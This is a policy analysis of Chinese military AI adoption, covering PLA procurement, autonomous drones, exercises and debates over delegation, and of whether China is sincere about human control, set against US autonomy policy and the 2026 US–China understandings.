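Reuters found that a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 indicated the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while only one referred to Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. Some of the examples involve planning and analysis, which suit language models better than steering a missile does. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the figures. If they are right, a staff officer could review only a tiny fraction of the output before acting on it.

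Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents that describe attempts to make drones that recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. Beihang University, known for military aviation research, applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions when it targets small drones and light aircraft. Reuters could not confirm that all of these products exist and noted that patents do not necessarily describe working technology.

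### Equipment

Unmanned systems were the focus of China's military parade in September 2025. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets. Spectators could see that the vehicles exist, and perhaps infer that factories can make several of them, but they could not tell whether the aircraft can choose a target or fly a mission without a remote pilot.

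The same limit applies to equipment that companies present for sale. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour, according to Reuters. Self-driving is a form of autonomy, but it is a different ability from deciding whom to shoot. A year later, at a defence show in Riyadh, a Chinese firm with state links presented a robot dog armed with four anti-tank missiles. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, calls it production-ready and built for export, but the commentary's description doesn't cover whether the robot can pick its own targets.

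Exercises are better evidence because soldiers have to use the equipment. State media have released images of armed robot dogs in PLA drills, but a photograph can't show whether a human operator is firing the weapon. In August 2026 People's Daily Online described an air force brigade in the Southern Theatre Command that was moving its drone unit from single tasks to supporting joint operations. Drones also give the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, a new way to get information on targets for other weapons to hit.

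*用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (Zhang, Li and Mao, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of who decides. It describes a training-centre exercise in which a Rocket Force brigade defended its position against an unidentified aircraft. Operators gathered the data on a screen. The commander judged the threat serious and put the unit on its highest alert, and troops at the real position moved their equipment into place. The unit was then ordered to jam the aircraft, but the umpires ruled that the jamming had failed. When the aircraft, a drone, was a kilometre away, the system was calculating wind, humidity and the target's movement to correct the weapon's aim.

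The software in this account did calculations for people, who made the judgements. The brigade had used AI to upgrade the simulator, which provides an intelligent opponent, copies the movements of real troops into a virtual battlefield and scores each team afterwards. PLA Daily's *用AI思维促进实战实训* (2026) describes similar uses elsewhere, such as a flight simulator that gives a fighter pilot a tactical assessment straight after a manoeuvre. Training is the part of intelligentization with the best public evidence of actual use, and it raises few of the concerns that diplomats discuss in Geneva.

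Progress is uneven between units. According to The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026), brigades are experimenting with ways to counter drones, and analysts warn that duplicated effort could slow them.

### Doubts among Chinese military writers

Bresnick's 2024 study is the main evidence that Chinese specialists have misgivings about military AI. He read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates had written twenty of those, and people in the defence industry another sixteen. These specialists expected a great deal from AI but thought the PLA lagged behind the American military in developing and fielding it. They worried about network security, communications in an intense war, and the collection and management of military data. They also considered the PLA's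 standards and its testing and evaluation practices too weak.

Many of these experts did not trust the systems themselves. They feared that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on friendly troops. In CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick writes that many of them worried that escalation could become rapid and uncontrollable, and even nuclear.

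Bresnick acknowledges that some authors had no access to secret programmes, and he makes no claim about the authors' influence. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he counted recommendations for future work as signs of a present weakness. That is sensible, but it may treat some routine advice as criticism.

The articles predate the current generation of AI, and the PLA kept buying despite the worries in them. The thousands of requests and contracts in the later CSET studies date from 2023 and 2024. The worries continued too. "Military rules before algorithms" (军规先于算法), a PLA Daily commentary of 1 October 2026, cautions that a technical advantage does not turn into combat capability by itself. Six weeks later, Sheng and colleagues devoted a good part of their article to risks. They wrote that even a developer may not understand how a system reaches its proposals, so a misjudgement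 may go unnoticed and it becomes hard to say who is responsible. They also warned that an enemy can poison the data, that one failed node can bring down the rest of a closely connected force, and that highly autonomous offensive weapons may make conflict more likely and upset strategic stability.

Their remedies are more concrete than anything in the Initiative, and could be built and inspected. They want standards for stability, with a test that every intelligent system must pass before it enters service. They also want a person to review results at certain points in the decision chain, and an automatic switch to human judgement whenever the system's confidence is low. But they present these measures as recommendations, and cite no existing PLA rule that requires either the tests or the human review. The PLA may have such rules in classified form, but other countries would have no way of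 knowing what they require.

The switch at low confidence would also miss errors the software makes with high confidence, for instance when an enemy has disguised a target. The drone would then attack without human approval.

Much of this caution is about fighting effectively. An army does not want weapons that hit its own troops or fail under jamming, so the PLA has a reason for restraint that does not depend on treaties or diplomatic promises. That reason would weaken as the technology became more reliable.

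### Party control and delegation

Since the summer of 2026, PLA writers have also been arguing over who may order an attack when time is short. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), drawing on the South China Morning Post, counts at least four PLA Daily articles since 30 July that favour giving frontline commanders more freedom. In the first, the writer called mission command the basic mode of distributed operations. Under mission command, a superior sets the objective and leaves the method to the subordinate.

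On 18 October Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. They proposed that a frontline unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards. On 2 November two researchers from the Air Force Research Institute wrote that time had become "a scarcer tactical resource than firepower" and described Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software. Delta lets troops hit a target in their assigned area without asking again if they received the authority beforehand.

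Shi and Zhao limit their proposals by keeping strategic and campaign-level operations under central command. The PLA's structure sets another limit, because a Party committee in each unit oversees major decisions and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. American analysts doubt that the Party will let officers decide for themselves, DroneXL reports. A speech Xi gave to the Politburo in July lends some support to their doubt. He told it to uphold the Party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces, and also asked for more unmanned technology.

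All of this concerns delegation to officers, and the PLA might treat delegation to machines differently. A leadership that dislikes independent judgement has a reason to keep people in charge of weapons, since it also loses control when software acts unexpectedly. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suggested in 2024 that centralised decision-making might even hamper the PLA's use of AI for decision support. But such a leadership might also prefer software to officers, because software has no political views and follows the rules that headquarters wrote. Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA lacks trust in its own officers' decision-making and sees AI decision support as a way to compensate.

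The second possibility is close to what Sheng and colleagues call empowerment by rules. Senior commanders would set the conditions for an attack in advance, and thousands of machines would apply them without waiting for input from junior officers. The Party could regard that as tighter control than it has today, even though no human would approve individual strikes. The article leaves out where a Party committee or commissar would take part in a decision that software makes in a fraction of a second.

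## How analysts judge China's sincerity

People who ask whether China is sincere about military AI may be asking whether Beijing believes the risks are real, whether it intends to limit its own forces, or whether it wants to limit other countries' forces. The answers can differ. A government may fear that software will start a war and still build the software, because it is more afraid of falling behind. It may also want a rule mainly to hold back a stronger rival and still follow the rule itself.

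Most judgements of China's conduct come close to one of four readings, which answer these questions differently.

| Reading | Does Beijing believe the risks are real? | Does it intend to limit itself? | Does it want to limit others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | Perhaps, but this doesn't affect what it builds | No | Only if this costs it nothing |
| Bargaining | Perhaps | Only in return for something | Yes, above all the United States |
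| Self-interested restraint | Yes | Yes, where a limit protects the leadership | Yes, where both sides face the same danger |
| Divided institutions | Some institutions do | The diplomats may, but the PLA decides | Yes |

### Language as cover

The most sceptical reading is that the initiative's language improves China's reputation without restricting what the PLA builds. Elsa Kania, an American researcher on the Chinese military, made an early version of this argument in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). She argued that Beijing was deliberately ambiguous about autonomous weapons, supporting a ban on their use while leaving itself room to develop them. This ambiguity is useful to China because nobody can accuse it of breaking a limit it has not defined.

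A newer version of this criticism concerns procedures. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told the news site Defense One that neither China nor Russia had publicly described how it ensures that its military AI works safely and reliably. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) quote the remark to rebut it in a paper for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

China's military build-up is weak evidence of insincerity, though sceptics often cite it as proof. China did not promise in the Initiative to stop the build-up, and the 2021 paper assumed that countries would go on developing advanced weapons. A state can enlarge its nuclear arsenal and still intend that only people will decide to launch. A Chinese weapon that broke one of China's own requirements, such as an armed drone whose operation nobody can suspend, would be better evidence. Public information is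 not enough to determine whether China has built one.

A sceptic can answer that China chose wording that no weapons programme could clearly breach, and then stayed out of the American declaration, which includes a promise to release information. But if China only wanted cover, a vague sentence would have been enough in 2021. Its diplomats instead asked that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. That motive also doesn't explain why Chinese specialists wrote about unreliable AI and escalation in Chinese-language journals, where few foreigners would read them.

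### The comparison with the United States

The United States also combines talk of responsible use with rapid adoption. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum of October 2024, according to *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis by CGAIG at Fudan University in Shanghai. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 also requires AI to be reliable and controllable and holds commanders personally accountable.

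Anyone who infers insincerity from China's build-up has to draw the same conclusion about the United States or point to a relevant difference. On 30 September, less than a week after Xi's visit to Washington, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, less than two weeks after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

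The Pentagon has had a public policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012, and last revised it in January 2023. According to the official summary from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and weapons must be shown to work under realistic conditions. US Senator Gallego (2026) adds that the procedures are meant to keep weapons within a geographic area, allow people to terminate their use, and protect them against enemy manipulation. An inspector could use these points to ask a drone's maker whether the drone stays inside its area after losing its radio link, and how it then ends its mission.

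Gallego's letter to Hegseth shows how a published rule can be used. He named the safeguards in the directive, asked six questions about friendly fire, civilian harm and allied territory, and set a two-week deadline for answers. The PLA has no known public counterpart to the directive, so neither a foreign diplomat nor a Chinese legislator could write such a letter about Chinese weapons.

The directive is looser than its defenders sometimes imply. It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that its definitions need an update because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

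Its future is also uncertain. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it or what a new text would keep. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the requirement of appropriate human judgment into its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passes that wording, the Pentagon will not be able to drop the requirement by rewriting its own policy.

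Responding to the charge that China lacks transparency, Zhu and Su argue that the United States writes rules earlier than other countries, including its own allies, because it has more advanced technology, more management experience and has used AI more in combat, and that American officials ignore this when they blame China. This argument was fair in March 2023, but it is weaker now that the PLA has issued thousands of requests for AI products, because a military that can specify a targeting system can also publish how it tests one.

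Another group of Chinese scholars, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026), write in a Fudan University report on trends in global AI governance that effective governance requires a government to show that human control of a system is credible and works in practice, not merely declare it. They warn that in many systems with a human nominally "in" or "on" the loop, the person only gives formal approval and has very little room to intervene. Their examples of AI in weapons and targeting are American: the Maven targeting system, Anthropic's Claude model used with Palantir's software, and the arms maker Anduril. China itself would find the report's standard hard to meet, because applying it to the PLA would require information that China doesn't publish.

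### Bargaining

One interpretation is that China, as the weaker military power, is using the Initiative to bargain. If Beijing expects the United States to gain more from military AI, a norm against seeking absolute military advantage would restrict the United States more than China. The Initiative's objection to technology monopolies would serve the same purpose, and its appeal to equal rights could win support among developing countries.

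Chinese scholars describe the grievance behind this more openly than Chinese diplomats do. Yao and colleagues write that under Trump the United States has shifted from seeking a relative lead over China to seeking an "absolute generational gap" (绝对代差). They also say that export controls and technology alliances leave smaller countries less choice. Someone who sees American policy this way would read the phrase "absolute military advantage" as a description of what Washington wants.

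Zhu and Su criticize the rules themselves, arguing that developed countries use "soft rules" (软规则), meaning non-binding principles and good practices, to build their own advantage and form small circles that exclude China. They cite, for example, a paper on "good practices" for autonomous weapons that the United States and its allies presented at the CCW in July 2022. By their account, the paper's backers held that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, that existing weapons were under meaningful human control, and that better technology would reduce the remaining risks. A country already building such weapons could accept these claims without changing its plans.

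Some analysts noticed at the Hague summit that governments had become more interested in regulating how armies behave than in limiting their equipment. They offer three possible reasons: nobody has defined the technology well enough to ban it, strong powers may want to secure their lead before they accept limits, and a country that shapes the language of "responsible AI" gains influence over later rules.

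The criticism has some force, but much of it also applies to China. Seven months after Zhu and Su wrote, Beijing published a sentence of this type, urging a prudent and responsible attitude without limiting any equipment. Exclusion doesn't explain China's record at the summits either, since China attended the 2024 summit in Seoul and chose not to endorse the result.

Two other facts fit the bargaining reading badly. First, China insists on the CCW as the forum, although Yao and colleagues call its consensus rule an important institutional obstacle. The rule gives Washington a veto, so Beijing would be unlikely to insist on the CCW if its main aim were to tie down the United States. Second, China does not offer developing countries what some of them have asked for. Zhu and Su report that Argentina and nine other technologically weaker states proposed a roadmap in 2022 for prohibiting autonomous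 weapons, and that these states wanted a ban to cover development and trade as well as use. China's five-part ban is much narrower.

If Beijing wanted access to chips in return for cooperation, it has had little success. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres, on the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting. According to Bessent, Xi nevertheless agreed to human involvement in military decisions.

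China may have wanted something other than chips, such as recognition as one of the two powers that write the rules. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) described both governments as competing to set the agenda in October while discussing whether the summit could produce cooperation on AI. A wish for status would explain why Beijing prefers leaders' statements with Washington to texts drafted in Seoul or The Hague. China could still mean what those statements say, since a government that bargains for a limit may well keep it as long as the other side does.

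### Self-interested restraint

China's leaders may also want some limits for their own sake. They have reason to fear an accident that starts a war, a crisis that moves faster than they can follow, and weapons that act without the Party's permission. The 2025 white paper says human control is needed to prevent "unauthorized actions." American policy reflects a similar self-interest. Small Wars Journal notes that the revised directive is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

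Bresnick's study of Chinese journals is the best evidence that specialists have this fear. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), the American analyst Gregory Allen found that Chinese officials had expressed a similar concern about an AI arms race in several diplomatic forums. But he also found that most of the leadership considered more military use of AI inevitable and pursued it aggressively.

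The main weakness of this reading, as Allen's second finding suggests, is that fear of a technology often leads governments to build more of it. This happens outside China too. Zhu and Su recount that at the Hague summit, the head of Amnesty International, Agnès Callamard, called for strict arms control because war is dirty. The Dutch general Onno Eichelsheim agreed that it is, but said the Netherlands would have to follow its rivals as they sped up.

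A supporter of this reading would reply that China should be expected to show restraint only where a limit is mutual or requires China to give up little. Yao and colleagues similarly recommend that governments lower their expectations of a single global framework and look for reciprocal limits on a few shared dangers. They think states should jointly define certain risks as intolerable, including misjudgement by autonomous weapons, and they want human supervision of systems used in strategic decisions to be a formal requirement. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the planned channel for AI incidents fit this pattern well.

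Leaders who feared losing control of their weapons would care most about being able to stop them, yet that demand has dropped out of China's main statements since 2021. They would also be unlikely to let the PLA's newspaper describe a future with humans out of the loop without at least asking for a reply. Self-interest in keeping control therefore explains China's caution about nuclear war and crises better than its position on ordinary battlefield weapons.

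### Divided institutions

It may be a mistake to treat China as a single actor when judging its sincerity. The Foreign Ministry writes most of the texts on military AI, but it doesn't command the PLA. Its diplomats may mean what they write and still be unable to make the PLA comply.

In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023), Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode look beyond official positions to how Chinese actors divide work between people and machines. In this approach, which Bode has also applied to other countries, standards of human control come partly from negotiation and partly from what engineers design and soldiers get used to. If that is right, the Foreign Ministry could keep using the term "human control" for years while the PLA's designs and training made it mean less in practice, without anyone having decided to deceive.

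But the defence ministry's spokesmen use the same language. Their statements may still reveal little about what the Central Military Commission has ordered, because the ministry mainly deals with foreigners and the press and doesn't command troops.

A split between ministries can't explain the statements of Xi, who heads the Party, the state and the Central Military Commission. In July 2026 he called for both human control of AI and an intelligent military system. He may see no conflict between the two, or he may leave the PLA to decide how much control is enough. In the second case a division would still matter, but it would be between Xi, who gives a general instruction, and the officers who turn it into requirements for equipment.

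### Reactions to the 2026 understandings

Analysts who commented on the September summit mostly expected small steps. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that both governments have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which she thought made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but told ABC that the two countries share some dangers, such as terrorist attacks that use AI. They thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, but that modest agreements could lead to closer diplomacy later. If Kreps is right, both governments may sincerely believe in the risks, but there is little reason to expect either to limit itself.

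The Shenzhen understanding has drawn less expert comment, perhaps because there is no published text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent presented the understanding as separate from the race for AI supremacy and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead. A commitment that does not restrict competition is easier for both governments to accept, but it gives them less reason to specify what it forbids.

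Some experts have already turned to civilian matters. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin five days after the Shenzhen meeting, proposed that the US–China dialogue next address what developers must do before they release an AI system. These duties would fall on companies, so the governments could discuss them without letting each other inspect their weapons. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the military understanding in writing.
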